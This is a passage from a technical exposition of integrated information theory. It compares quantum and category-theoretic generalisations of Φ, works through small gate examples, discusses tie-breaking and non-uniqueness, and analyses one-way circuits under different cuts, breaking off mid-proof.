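Tull and Kleiner say that this theory is "precisely" IIT(Quant). Kleiner and Tull also present it as a special case of their general definition, but in their preprint they write the cut differently:

| | Zanardi and colleagues | Tull and Kleiner | Kleiner and Tull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a cut | severs influence both ways | severs influence both ways | replaces one part's state with noise, then applies the whole of T |
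| State outside a subsystem | noise | present state | present state |
| Time evolution | unital channels | all channels | all channels |
| Distance between repertoires | trace distance | left open | trace distance |
| Cause and effect halves of a concept | averaged | added | added |

The quantum cut in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (Kleiner and Tull) resembles a directional cut but removes too much. A directional cut should hide one part's state only from the other part, but this one does not copy the state, so it hides it from both. For two qubits that are in pure states and never interact, noise on qubit 2 destroys that qubit's constraint on its own past and future, so its concept vanishes and the pair has Φ = 1/2 by the paper's distance. Φ is 0 under Zanardi and colleagues' definition and under the cut in *Integrated Information in Process Theories* (Tull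 and Kleiner), which matches the original directional cut exactly.

IIT(Quant) and Zanardi and colleagues' theory also treat subsystems differently. Suppose a third qubit controls whether two others swap. When the third qubit is on, the other two undergo an ordinary swap in IIT(Quant), for which Zanardi and colleagues' formula gives Φ = 1/2. But Zanardi and colleagues randomise the third qubit when they consider the pair, so the pair's evolution becomes an even mixture of swapping and doing nothing. Its Φ then falls to between 7/32 and 11/32, depending on how one breaks ties between purviews. The two theories can therefore give different results for which part of a network is a complex.

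For a whole network with unital evolution, the claim very nearly holds. With the trace distance, extended to states of any total weight, IIT(Quant) gives exactly twice Zanardi and colleagues' Φ for every network. For other channels, T† has the normalisation problem described earlier, and the Petz recovery map is a natural replacement. With noise as the prior state, the Petz map is trace-preserving when T maps noise to a full-rank state, and it reduces to T† when T is unital.

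Tull and Kleiner also propose IIT(CStar), which covers systems with both quantum and classical parts. One such system is a qubit and an ordinary bit. At each step, measuring the qubit sets the bit's new value, and the bit's old value sets the qubit's new state. If the bit is 0 and the qubit is in state 0, this works like a swap, and Φ is 1/2 by Zanardi and colleagues' formula. If the qubit is in |+⟩ instead, the measurement result is random, so the qubit constrains nothing. Only the bit's concept remains, and Φ drops to 1/4. A swap of two qubits has Φ = 1/2 for any pair of pure states, but here the classical bit makes two of the qubit's states special.

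For CStar, Tull and Kleiner take the distance from the algebra's norm, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue of a difference. Under this norm, an even mixture of two outcomes and an even mixture of four are 1/4 apart, while their trace distance is 1/2. IIT(CStar) therefore matches neither Zanardi and colleagues' theory on quantum systems nor IIT(Class) on classical ones. Using the trace distance throughout would remove both mismatches. IIT(CStar) would still contain only the toy version of classical IIT, and Tull and Kleiner leave combining quantum IIT with the full IIT 3.0 to future work.

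### A quantum measure that agrees with the classical one

In *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism*, Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023) object that the 2018 theory does not reduce to classical IIT even when a quantum system behaves classically, so values from the two theories cannot be compared. They set out to build a quantum version of φ, based on IIT 4.0, that does reduce to the classical measure in such cases. The paper was published in *Entropy* as *Computing the Integrated Information of a Quantum Mechanism*.

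CNOT is a good test because it has an exact classical counterpart. When its inputs are definite bits, the control comes out unchanged and the target comes out as the XOR of the two inputs. Suppose the target is 0 and the control is unknown. Both outputs then equal the control, so they are correlated, but the target did not cause the correlation. Under Zanardi and colleagues' definitions, the target still gets φ = 1/2 over the two outputs. Classical IIT removes this correlation by computing a separate repertoire for each element and multiplying them together.

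The same procedure does not work unchanged for qubits, because some of their correlations are entanglement that the mechanism itself produced. Albantakis and colleagues therefore check which qubits in the purview are entangled with one another, keep each entangled group together, and multiply the states of the separate groups. On the cause side, they group the qubits of the mechanism instead.

They also replace the trace distance, which they see as suited to an experimenter choosing a measurement, with a quantum form of version 4.0's intrinsic difference. Write the repertoire as a mixture of orthogonal states |i⟩ with probabilities p<sub>i</sub>, and the split repertoire as a mixture of states |j⟩ with probabilities q<sub>j</sub>. The measure is the largest value, over i, of

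p<sub>i</sub> × (log₂ p<sub>i</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> |⟨i|j⟩|² log₂ q<sub>j</sub>).

When a repertoire is compared with noise, this picks out the repertoire's most probable state. To compute φ, one first finds that state, then evaluates the same expression for it against the split repertoire.

For CNOT, with A as the control and B as the target, the effects are:

| Input state of A, B | Mechanisms with an effect | φ of each |
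|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | A; A and B together | 1 |
| −, + | B; A and B together | 1 |
| +, 0 | A and B together | 2 |
| 0, + | A; B | 1 |

The first row matches the classical gate, and B alone has no effect, as intended. In the second row, B acts as the control and A as the target. The direction of influence through a CNOT therefore depends on the state, which will matter for one-way circuits. The third input produces a Bell state, in which each output qubit is random on its own, so only the pair has an effect. In the last row, neither qubit affects the other.

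The causes differ from the effects. In the first row, where both outputs are 1, the target's output alone also has a cause with φ = 1/2. A target output of 1 means that the inputs differed, but it does not determine which of them was 1. Zanardi and colleagues' Φ is the same for a process and its reverse, but this measure and classical IIT lack that symmetry.

The same method can describe the structure of an entangled state. Taking the identity as the time evolution, Albantakis and colleagues compare two well-known entangled states of three qubits:

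- The GHZ state is a superposition of 000 and 111. Ignoring one qubit leaves the other two correlated but not entangled, so only all three together have a φ above zero.
- The W state is a superposition of 001, 010 and 100. Ignoring one qubit leaves the other two entangled, and each single qubit is more likely to be 0 than 1. Every subset therefore has a φ above zero, about 0.28 for a single qubit.

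A description of the whole state as "maximally entangled" would miss this difference.

A drawback of the rule for sorting correlations is that a tiny change in noise can remove a mechanism from the structure. Suppose that a CNOT gate turns +, 0 into a Bell state but sometimes replaces both outputs with random qubits. As the probability of replacement rises, the entanglement weakens, and it disappears when the probability reaches 2/3. Just before that point, the pair's φ is close to 1/2. At that point, the outputs count as separate, so the rule discards all the remaining correlation and φ drops to zero. Zanardi and colleagues' φ for the pair falls smoothly and is still 1/6 where the entanglement disappears. The rule is also hard to apply to larger systems, because there is no general, practical test for which groups of qubits in a mixed state are entangled.

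### Why there is no Φ for the whole system

Albantakis and colleagues calculate φ for mechanisms but not φ<sub>s</sub> or Φ for a system. They think the mathematics could be extended to both, and that the obstacles are mostly conceptual. One obstacle is that part of an entangled system is in a mixed state even when the whole is in a pure one. IIT requires a conscious system to have specific causes and effects, and it is unclear whether a system in a mixed state can meet that requirement.

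Another obstacle is that a classical system needs feedback among its units to have a positive φ<sub>s</sub>, which presupposes that the units persist from one step to the next. Neurons and transistors plausibly do, but it is less clear that a qubit keeps its identity as a causal unit when an operation transforms the joint state of several qubits. The theory also does not determine which qubits to use, an issue that Albantakis and colleagues set aside.

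Measurement is the hardest case. Before a measurement, one can calculate the distribution over its possible results, so the effect repertoire is well defined. Afterwards, infinitely many earlier states could have led to the same result, and Albantakis and colleagues know of no method for assigning probabilities to them. The Petz map with noise as the prior would give an answer, but one would have to argue that the answer describes causes. Albantakis and colleagues add that the amount of cause information may depend on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. If collapse is genuinely random, the state after a measurement has almost no cause information, whereas in a deterministic theory with hidden variables it might have much more. Interpretations without collapse avoid the problem, but IIT would then apply to the quantum state of the whole universe and would have no principled way to look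 for conscious systems inside a single branch.

Their cause repertoires cover only unitary evolution, which excludes irreversible gates such as AND. One can build an AND gate from reversible quantum gates by adding qubits, but those qubits change the causal structure and one cannot simply ignore them. A classical circuit can therefore be compared directly with its quantum description only in special cases like CNOT.

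### Φ and the collapse of the wave function

Some physicists and philosophers have given integrated information a role in quantum collapse. In standard quantum mechanics, a measurement collapses a superposition to a single result, but the theory does not define what counts as a measurement. Kremnizer and Ranchin (2014), in *Integrated Information-induced quantum collapse*, proposed that all systems collapse spontaneously, at a rate that depends on their quantum integrated information. Their measure depends only on the system's state, not on how the system evolves, so it is not a version of the Φ discussed above. *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018) instead proposes that collapse gives Φ a definite value. It argues that quantum theory must have an operator for Φ because Φ is a well-defined property of any system.

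That argument fails for Zanardi and colleagues' Φ. For a gate that reverses the sign of the state 11 and leaves 00, 01 and 10 unchanged, Φ is zero in all four states. An operator representing Φ would therefore give zero on each of them and on every superposition of them. But Φ is at least 1/2 when both qubits are in |+⟩, which is such a superposition.

Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, combined IIT with an established model of spontaneous collapse, using Zanardi and colleagues' theory for the quantum part. They found that the quantum Zeno effect, in which constant measurement prevents a system from changing, rules out the simple versions. If Φ could never enter a superposition, a system that started with Φ = 0 would stay there, so nothing could become conscious. More complex versions remain compatible with the evidence, and experiments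 with quantum computers could in principle test some of them. They conclude only that the research programme is worth exploring. *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness* (2020) raises another problem. If collapse depends only on Φ, a superposition of two states with the same Φ will never collapse. The two-unit loop has four states with equal Φ but different experiences, so a quantum version could remain in a superposition of different experiences.

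*Integrated Information in Relational Quantum Dynamics (RQD)* (2025) used Φ to weight the information that two quantum systems share, as part of a speculative measure of awareness. It assumes that each system already has a value of Φ, but neither quantum version of the theory can yet provide one for a brain.

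## Are the answers unique, and can category theory make them so?

IIT's calculation repeatedly picks the most integrated candidate, but several candidates can tie, as the first example showed. Kleiner and Tull concede that ties can occur in both classical and quantum IIT, and that picking a different candidate can change the result considerably, including Φ. Tull and Kleiner say the algorithm as it stands is "not even well-defined".

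If two splits tie because both change a repertoire by 1/6, the choice between them is harmless, since φ is 1/6 either way. Ties between purviews matter because the calculation keeps the chosen purview's repertoire as well as its φ, and later measures how far a cut changes that repertoire. The cut can change the repertoires of two purviews by different amounts even if their φ is the same.

### One system with several values of Φ

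Take an AND gate, A, and an OR gate, B, both now off. Each gate's two inputs are its own previous state and the other gate's previous state.

A being off rules out only one previous state, the one in which both gates were on. This mirrors the OR gate in the first example, and again A alone, B alone and the pair tie as causes, each with φ = 1/6. A being off now also lowers the probability that A will be on next from 1/4 to 0, and the probability that B will be on next from 3/4 to 1/2. Both probabilities fall by 1/4, so A, B and the pair tie as effects, each with φ = 1/4. Similarly, B's three possible causes tie at 1/2 and its three possible effects at 1/4. The concepts of A and B therefore have φ = 1/6 and φ = 1/4. The two gates together add no concept, because B being off already determines the whole previous state.

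Now cut B's influence on A. (The opposite cut never gives a smaller total.) The result depends on which of the tied purviews one picked:

| Purview picked for each gate | Change in A's concept | Change in B's concept | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the gate itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both gates | 1/6 | 1/4 | 13/144 ≈ 0.09 |
| the other gate | 1/3 | 1/2 | 13/72 ≈ 0.18 |

Φ is 1/6 of the first change plus 1/4 of the second. In the first row, the cut does not change any chosen repertoire, so the network counts as unintegrated. In the last row, the cut destroys the chosen constraints, and each gate has to switch to another purview.

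Any irregularity in a real system would break the ties that occur between idealised gates, but the irregularity would then determine Φ. If each gate very occasionally misreads the other gate's state, each gate becomes its own core cause and core effect, and Φ is close to 0. If each gate instead very occasionally misreads its own state, the other gate becomes its core cause and core effect, and Φ is close to 0.18. This holds however small the error rate is. Noise therefore gives Φ a unique value, but no measurement of limited precision could establish it.

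### How common the problem is

Researchers have known about such ties since at least 2012. *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, by Jake Hanson and Sara Walker (2023), measured how much the ties matter for published results. Hanson and Walker modified the PyPhi software to follow every tied candidate to the end of the calculation and list every Φ value that the definition allows.

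For the AND and OR gates, the list has 83 values, including zero. The published value, 0.0903, matches the middle row of the table. PyPhi selects the largest of several tied purviews, which here is both gates.

Hanson and Walker analysed ten published systems of two to five elements, which were among the few small enough to analyse. Only one, a two-element photodiode, had a single Φ value. (The two-unit loop from earlier also has no ties.) Another, a three-element part of a model of the fission yeast cell cycle, has a published Φ of 0.09, but the definition allows 244 values from 0 to 0.83. The original study took the positive value as a sign that this part of the network was integrated, and connected integration with biological autonomy. The definition also allows Φ = 0, which would support neither claim.

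Hanson and Walker could analyse only tiny systems, and deterministic gates with symmetrical rules are especially likely to produce ties, so these counts do not show that larger systems have the same problem. The number of tied cause-effect structures also varies widely between systems of the same size, from just a few to thousands among three-element systems. But nearly all exact values of Φ come from small systems of this kind, so the ties affect most of the evidence about how the measure behaves.

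### Rules for breaking ties

Hanson and Walker discuss four earlier proposals:

| Proposal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Pick the largest tied purview (Oizumi and colleagues) | several may have the same size |
| Pick the smallest tied purview (Krohn and Ostwald) | several may have the same size |
| Add up the tied values in a revised formula for Φ (Krohn and Ostwald) | ignores the shapes of the repertoires |
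| Pick none of them (Moon) | gives Φ = 0 for networks that seem integrated |

Moon argues that a purview exists, from the system's own perspective, only if it makes a difference. If two purviews tie for the largest φ, deleting either one leaves that maximum unchanged, so neither makes a difference. This reasoning eliminates every concept for the AND and OR gates, even though each gate combines two inputs.

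The first proposal works better than this list suggests. In version 3.0, if two purviews tie as core effects, their union is also a core effect. The distance between two effect repertoires is the sum of the distances for each element, because version 3.0 multiplies the repertoires element by element. Any split of the mechanism and the union also splits the mechanism from at least part of one of the two purviews, or divides that purview, so the distance it produces is at least that purview's φ. There is therefore always exactly one largest core effect. A similar argument applies to the causes of a single gate.

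It does not cover the causes of a group of gates. Suppose two OR gates share the inputs X and Y, and both gates are on. Given either gate alone, the probability that X was on is 2/3. Version 3.0 multiplies these probabilities as if the gates were independent evidence, which gives 4/5 after rescaling. Leaving out one gate changes 4/5 back to 2/3, so the pair has φ = 2/15 over X, and likewise over Y. But over X and Y together, the second gate adds nothing to the first, so φ is zero. X and Y are therefore tied, they have the same size, and their union is not a candidate. PyPhi picks whichever comes first in its list.

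In version 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues deal with part of the problem by finding the complex first, so a tie between purviews can no longer change which system is conscious. Whole systems can still tie. If overlapping candidates tie for the largest φ<sub>s</sub>, version 4.0 skips them and takes the next best candidate that is unique.

This rule gives a definite answer, but tiny changes in the system can alter it. For example, if every pair in a trio of identical units has φ<sub>s</sub> = 0.2 and the whole trio has 0.1, the three overlapping pairs tie, so the trio is the complex. If a tiny irregularity raises one pair to 0.2001, that pair becomes the complex and the third unit is excluded. Ties between purviews inside a complex also still affect Φ, because the relations that contribute to it depend on which purviews overlap. Always choosing the option with the largest Φ makes the value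 of Φ unique but not the structure, since two options that are mirror images of each other always have the same Φ.

### What a functor would require

Symmetry also limits what category theory can do here. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. In a process theory, the arrows are the processes. A *functor* maps one category to another, sending objects to objects, arrows to arrows, and identity arrows to identity arrows. Composing two arrows and then applying the functor gives the same result as applying the functor to each arrow and then composing.

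Tull and Kleiner think it would be natural for a generalised IIT to be a functor from a category of systems to a category of experiences. So far, IIT has only the part that concerns objects, which gives each system an experience space and each of its states an experience in that space. Nobody has specified the arrows. The process theory C does not supply them automatically, because its arrows connect objects such as bits and qubits, whereas a system in IIT(C) also includes a decomposition set and a time evolution.

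The choice of arrows determines how much the requirement constrains the map from systems to experiences. If the only arrows are identities, every such map is a functor. The arrows should at least include relabellings, which rename a system's elements and change nothing else. Relabelling a system should only rename the corresponding parts of its experience. If there are no ties, the algorithm meets this requirement because none of its steps uses the elements' names.

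This requirement can fail when there are ties. In the example of the two OR gates, if the rest of the network treats X and Y alike and both are in the same state, swapping them returns exactly the same system, so it should also return the same experience. But if a rule picks X as the core cause, the swap turns it into Y, so no rule that picks just one of them can satisfy the requirement. A functorial version of IIT would have to keep both tied purviews, keep neither, or go on to a candidate with no tie. Moon's proposal, version 4.0's rule for overlapping systems, and the method of adding up tied values all satisfy the requirement because they treat tied candidates alike, while PyPhi fails it because its choice depends on the order of a list.

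Inclusions of subsystems are harder. Kleiner and Tull expect that one can usually embed a subsystem's experience space in that of the whole system, which gives an arrow between the spaces. But this arrow need not send the subsystem's actual experience to the whole system's actual experience. In the earlier two-unit loop, neither unit has a concept alone, while the pair has two, and embedding a unit's empty set of concepts cannot produce them. A weaker result holds if a rule for ties has made Φ unique. Φ then cannot decrease from part to whole, because every candidate in the search for the part's major complex is also a candidate in the search for the whole system's. This makes Φ a functor from subsystems, ordered by inclusion, to numbers, ordered by size. But any quantity defined as a maximum over subsystems has the same property, so it reveals little about IIT.

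### Could universal properties replace the maxima?

Kleiner and Tull suggest in a footnote that category theory might remove the ties altogether. Mathematicians often use *universal properties* to show that exactly one object meets some description. For example, the intersection of two sets is the only set that is contained in both and contains every other set contained in both. The intersection is also a *limit*, a general construction that combines several objects and the arrows between them. Kleiner and Tull propose that one might drop the requirement that experiences have distances between them, and reformulate the algorithm with limits.

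They do not develop the idea, and none of the later categorical work described below provides such an algorithm. Tull and Kleiner's definition of integration for arbitrary processes is a first step, but it still takes a minimum over distances.

The first of two obstacles is that a universal property determines an object only up to isomorphism, so objects connected by invertible arrows count as interchangeable. Suppose we draw an arrow from each purview of the AND gate to every other purview whose φ is at least as large. A purview with the largest φ then has a universal property, since every purview has exactly one arrow to it. But all three tied purviews have this property, and the arrows between them make them isomorphic. This counts as uniqueness in category theory, but the tied purviews are not interchangeable in IIT, because the next step of its calculation gives Φ = 0 for one of them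 and 0.18 for another.

Ordering the tied purviews by inclusion instead gives a unique choice of core effect in version 3.0, because the largest core effect contains all the others. It doesn't give a unique choice of cause for the two OR gates, because X and Y are both core causes and no core cause contains them both.

The second obstacle is that limits do not define magnitudes. Without distances between experiences, the algorithm has no φ to compare and no obvious way to obtain Φ. A version of IIT without distances might still determine a structure, but it would need another way to determine the amount of consciousness.

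### Starting from experience

Other researchers apply category theory to the relation between IIT and experience without changing the algorithm, as Tsuchiya, Taguchi and Saigo did in *Using category theory to assess the relationship between consciousness and integrated information theory* (2016). According to IIT, an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure, but identity is hard to test when one side is subjective and the other mathematical. Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest treating experiences as one category and cause-effect structures as another, then asking whether a functor connects them. For instance, if one experience becomes another when we ignore its colour, there should be a matching arrow between the two cause-effect structures.

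This replaces an all-or-nothing claim with a series of smaller ones, some of which experiments could check. It is still a research programme rather than a theorem, since Tsuchiya and his colleagues do not construct the functor. Their proposal also takes cause-effect structures from IIT's existing algorithm, so it gives no new number or structure for any system. Where ties leave several cause-effect structures, someone must choose one before the proposal can be applied.

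Phillips and Tsuchiya (2024) argue in *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness* that the six axioms of IIT 4.0 all follow from the notion of a universal property. The axioms state that experience exists, exists for itself, is specific, is unified, has definite borders and has structure.

Phillips and Tsuchiya's main example is the experience of space, such as looking at the night sky. The sky contains spots, which can overlap, merge or lie inside one another. If the spots are the open sets of a topological space, they form a category in which an arrow from one spot to another means that the second contains the first. Overlaps and unions then have universal properties, and so does the whole sky, because every spot has exactly one arrow to it. Phillips and Tsuchiya note that the axiom about structure accounts for most of the description in this example, while the others mostly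 repeat that one particular space exists.

To separate the axioms, they attach data to the regions of space. A *presheaf* assigns a set of possible data to each region, along with a rule for restricting the data to smaller regions. They illustrate this with the saying about red skies at night and in the morning:

| | Western sky | Eastern sky |
|---|---|---|
| Evening | red | black |
| Morning | black | red |

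The columns correspond to the structure of the experience, the fact that the rows form one set corresponds to its unity, and the absence of other possible rows corresponds to its definite borders.

This account of unity is too weak to replace φ. Phillips and Tsuchiya acknowledge that the data for the whole space always form just one set, even if that set is empty. The condition therefore always holds, even for two unrelated systems considered together. IIT needs an axiom that rules out such pairs.

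Their appendix contains a more promising idea. A *sheaf* is a presheaf in which local data that agree wherever regions overlap always combine into exactly one global datum. West and east do not overlap, so a sheaf would have to allow all four combinations of red and black, but the table has only two. Every presheaf has a nearest sheaf, which here adds the two missing rows, and a universal property determines it uniquely. Comparing the table with its nearest sheaf resembles the comparison behind φ, between a whole and what remains if one keeps only the parts and lets them vary independently. If the rows are treated as equally likely, going from two to four loses one bit. So universal properties may be better suited to defining the split version of something than to choosing among tied candidates. However, Phillips and Tsuchiya do not turn the comparison into a measure or say how to get the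 table from a physical system.

Phillips and Tsuchiya describe one construction that anyone could carry out for a given network. If x causes y and y causes z, one can order the three and define a set as open if it contains every later effect of its members. This gives four open sets: the empty set, {z}, {y, z} and {x, y, z}. They suggest that the spatial structure of experience could emerge from causal relations in roughly this way, by a universal construction.

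In the two-unit loop, feedback makes each unit a later effect of the other, so any open set that contains one must contain both. The only open sets are therefore the empty set and the whole loop. The same happens in any network where every unit can eventually influence every other, and in version 3.0 a system of several units with Φ above zero must be such a network. Applied directly to the units, the construction thus gives the same trivial space for every system of several units that IIT regards as conscious. Treating each unit at each moment as a separate point would avoid this, but the space would then describe a stretch of the system's history rather than its present state.

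Phillips and Tsuchiya present their approach as a theory about theories, and acknowledge that they say little about IIT's postulates, the rules that turn the axioms into a calculation. They also accept that not every topological space is an experience. Universal properties appear throughout mathematics, including where nobody expects consciousness, so having one cannot be sufficient for being conscious. Phillips and Tsuchiya show that structures with universal properties can describe the content of IIT's axioms. This is weaker than deriving the axioms, and it does not yield a Φ for any system.

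Sridhar Mahadevan's *Consciousness as a Functor* (2025) restates global workspace theory rather than building on IIT, although its title suggests an answer to Tull and Kleiner's question. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Mahadevan's functor carries contents between unconscious and conscious memory.

### Integrated information as cohomology

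Manin and Marcolli (2020), in *Homotopy Theoretic and Categorical Models of Neural Information Networks*, come closer to the functoriality that Tull and Kleiner want. They study networks whose parts carry resources, such as information or energy, and require the assignment of resources to be compatible with how subnetworks combine, so their framework has arrows from the start. They then functorially assign each network an information structure, roughly a collection of random variables ordered by how much each reveals.

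To these structures they apply *cohomology*, a method from topology that detects global features of something by studying how its pieces fit together. The connection with information comes from the chain rule for entropy,

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. In information cohomology, this rule is the condition that makes entropy a *cocycle*, the basic ingredient of the method. Manin and Marcolli use this framework to formulate a cohomological version of integrated information.

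They reformulate a quantity from information geometry rather than the Φ of version 3.0. To calculate it, one takes the joint distribution of a system's present and next states and finds the closest distribution in which the parts no longer influence one another. The integrated information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. There are no purviews to choose, so the ties that occur in version 3.0 cannot arise. Several ways of dividing the system may give the same smallest divergence, but the integrated information is the same for all of them.

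Of these programmes, this one offers the clearest way to calculate a number for a given system, because one can compute the divergence for any small network with a known joint distribution. But that number comes from the geometric measure, and the cohomology adds a way to relate the results for different networks. The measure also lacks much of what makes IIT a theory of experience. It averages over a system's possible states, so it does not distinguish a brain's state at one moment from its state at the next, and it has no concepts that could describe what an experience is like.

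## Do one-way circuits still have zero integrated information?

IIT 3.0 assigns Φ = 0 to a one-way circuit because some directional cut leaves the circuit unchanged. IIT(C) has only symmetric cuts, so this argument does not apply to it. A weaker result holds in every process theory, but it covers only parts that do not influence each other in either direction.

### Parts that do not interact

Suppose a system has two parts, L and R, and its time evolution is just two causal processes side by side, T = f ⊗ g, with f acting on L and g on R. The symmetric cut runs T on L with noise in place of R, then discards the new state of R. This gives

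T<sub>L</sub> = f · (disc<sub>R</sub> ∘ g ∘ mix<sub>R</sub>) = f.

The factor in brackets is 1 because g is causal, so discarding its output is the same as discarding its input, and discarding noise gives 1. Similarly, T<sub>R</sub> = g, so the cut system evolves by f ⊗ g, which is T. The cut system is therefore identical to the original and has the same Q-shape. If every experience is at distance zero from itself, the integration level of the whole is zero.

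The proof doesn't use probabilities or density matrices, so it covers Class, Quant and CStar. It assumes, however, that the cut leaves the present state unchanged. A cut that also splits the state can give a positive value even when nothing interacts, as in the Bell pair example.

The converse also holds for T. A symmetric cut always produces two processes side by side, so it can leave T unchanged only if T already had that form.

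A whole made of independent parts can still contain a conscious complex, such as a loop inside L. For definite states, every complex lies entirely within L or R. But IIT(Class) also allows uncertain states, which can connect the parts. Suppose L consists of the bits X and X′, and R of Y and Y′. At each step X flips if X′ is 1, Y flips if Y′ is 1, and X′ and Y′ stay as they are. L and R never interact. Now let X′ and Y′ be random but equal. The subsystem consisting of X and Y evolves with X′ and Y′ in their present state, so either both X and Y flip or neither does. This is the shared coin toss from earlier, and it gives the pair Φ = 1/2. Version 3.0 avoids the problem because each of its elements is always in a definite state.

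### A chain of three units

In a one-way system, influence crosses between the parts, so the proof above does not apply. The smallest example has two units, A and B, where A takes a random value at each step and B copies A. It has Φ = 0 with either kind of cut. A has no cause and B has no effect, so there are no concepts for a cut to change.

With a third unit, the two kinds of cut disagree. Let C copy B:

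a′ = random,  b′ = a,  c′ = b.

Suppose all three units are now 1. This T maps noise to noise, so the dagger formula for causes needs no rescaling. T† runs the chain backwards, from C to A.

| Mechanism | Cause | Effect | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | B will be 1 | 0 |
| B | A was 1 | C will be 1 | 1/2 |
| C | B was 1 | none | 0 |
| Any group of units | nothing beyond the above | nothing beyond the above | 0 |

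The chain has exactly one concept, which belongs to B. Its cause and effect each fix one bit that would otherwise be random, so each has distance 1/2. Groups add no concepts because each unit's next value depends on at most one other unit, so one can always split a group without changing its repertoires.

C does not influence A or B, so a directional cut that blocks influence from C to A and B leaves T unchanged, and Φ = 0. The same argument applies to every smaller set of units in the chain. Version 4.0 also has directional cuts, so it gives zero too.

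There are three symmetric cuts:

| Split | What B loses | Change in the Q-shape |
|---|---|---|
| A from B and C | its cause | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| C from A and B | its effect | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| B from A and C | both | 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2 |

The smallest change is 1/4. No pair of units has a concept when the third is fixed at 1, so the major complex is the whole chain, with Φ = 1/4 in IIT(Class). With the null concept, Φ would be 1/2. For this chain, version 3.0's repertoires and distances give the same φ values as IIT(Class), so the difference between Φ = 0 and Φ = 1/4 comes entirely from the cuts.

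Φ stays at 1/4 as the chain gets longer, because cutting off the first unit removes only the second unit's cause. In chains of four or more units, however, the whole chain ties with shorter stretches of itself for the major complex.

The value is positive because, with symmetric cuts, IIT requires only individual mechanisms to have both a cause and an effect. B meets this requirement, with a cause in A and an effect in C, even though A only sends and C only receives. A directional cut applies the same requirement to whole parts of the system, and the chain fails it because C has no effect on the rest.

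This seems a good reason to prefer directional cuts where they are available. If one thinks a gate must both affect the system and be affected by it, it would be odd not to require the same of a group of gates. With symmetric cuts, the one-way "zombies" that Oizumi and colleagues construct would also not be guaranteed to have Φ = 0.

### Adding a little feedback

Real systems are rarely perfectly one-way, so it matters whether integrated information stays zero when there is a small amount of feedback. Suppose A copies C with probability ε and is otherwise random. At ε = 0 the system is the chain, and at ε = 1 it is a ring in which every unit copies its predecessor.

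A now has a weak cause in C, and C has a weak effect on A, so both have concepts with φ = ε/2. The least damaging directional cut blocks the influence of C on A. A loses its cause and C its effect, each a change of ε/2 in a concept with φ = ε/2, so

Φ = 2 × (ε/2)² = ε²/2.

The least damaging symmetric cut separates A from the other two units. It causes the same losses and also takes away A's effect (a change of ε/4) and B's cause (1/4):

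Φ = 1/4 + ε/4 + ε²/2.

| Feedback ε | Φ with directional cuts | Φ with symmetric cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With directional cuts, slight feedback gives a slightly positive Φ, so zero is a reasonable approximation for systems that are nearly one-way. The null concept changes the formula to (ε + ε²)/2, which also goes to zero as ε does. With symmetric cuts, the chain and the ring differ only in degree, and ε = 0 is not a special case.

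### Why the directional cut does not carry over

As explained earlier, a directional cut uses one part's present state twice, and no quantum process copies every state. A controlled swap shows that, in general, no other quantum process has the same outcome as the cut. It acts on three qubits, X, Y and F, swapping X and Y if F is 1 and leaving them in place if F is 0. Suppose a cut blocks the influence of Y and F on X. With noise in place of Y and F, X should keep its state half the time and otherwise become random. Y and F should behave as before, so when F is 1, Y should receive X's state exactly. X's state would then have to arrive in Y intact and also survive in X half the time. No quantum process can do this for an unknown state, because delivering the state perfectly to one place leaves no information about it anywhere else. Ordinary bits don't have this problem, because one can read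 X and use its value twice.

One could choose a basis for each qubit and copy only the basis states, but the result about independent parts would no longer hold. Copying the states 0 and 1 turns the superposition |+⟩ into noise. Two qubits in |+⟩ that never interact would then have positive Φ, because the cut would destroy one qubit's constraint on itself.

Tull and Kleiner suggest that "leaks" might help to combine quantum IIT with IIT 3.0. A leak is a process, such as copying a bit, that passes information about a system elsewhere without disturbing the system. A leak from a purely quantum system carries no information about its state, so leaks could supply directional cuts for the classical parts of a mixed system but not for its qubits.

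One can still recognise one-way systems in any process theory, even without a directional cut. R has no influence on L if discarding R's new state leaves a process that ignores R's old state:

(id<sub>L</sub> ⊗ disc<sub>R</sub>) ∘ T = f ⊗ disc<sub>R</sub>, for some process f.

*Causal and localizable quantum operations* (Beckman et al., 2001) calls quantum operations of this kind *semicausal*. In the paper's terms, R cannot signal to L, because no action on R beforehand can change what one finds in L afterwards.

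This suggests a simple repair for IIT(C): set Φ to zero whenever some split passes the test, and use symmetric cuts otherwise. The chain would then have Φ = 0. However, any feedback, however weak, would make the chain fail the test and Φ jump to just over 1/4, so the zero would no longer be useful for systems that are only nearly one-way.

### In closed quantum systems, influence is mutual

In closed quantum systems, which evolve unitarily, the choice of cut makes no difference to whether a one-way system has zero Φ. Beckman and colleagues prove that if a unitary evolution does not allow R to signal to L, it consists of two independent evolutions, one on each part, so either both parts influence each other or neither does.

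Their proof is short. Write the unitary as

U = Σ λ<sub>μ</sub> L<sub>μ</sub> ⊗ R<sub>μ</sub>,

where the numbers λ<sub>μ</sub> are positive. One can always choose the operators L<sub>μ</sub> to be orthogonal, meaning that L<sub>ν</sub>†L<sub>μ</sub> has trace zero whenever μ and ν differ, and likewise the R<sub>μ</sub>. If there is only one term, U is a product and the proof is finished.

Now prepare L in a maximally entangled state with a reference system that U does not touch, and prepare R in a pure state ψ. Apply U and discard R. The state of L and the reference system is then, up to an overall factor,

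Σ λ<sub>μ</sub>λ<sub>ν</sub> ⟨ψ|R<sub>ν</sub>†R<sub>μ</sub>|ψ⟩ |L<sub>μ</sub>⟩⟨L<sub>ν</sub>|,

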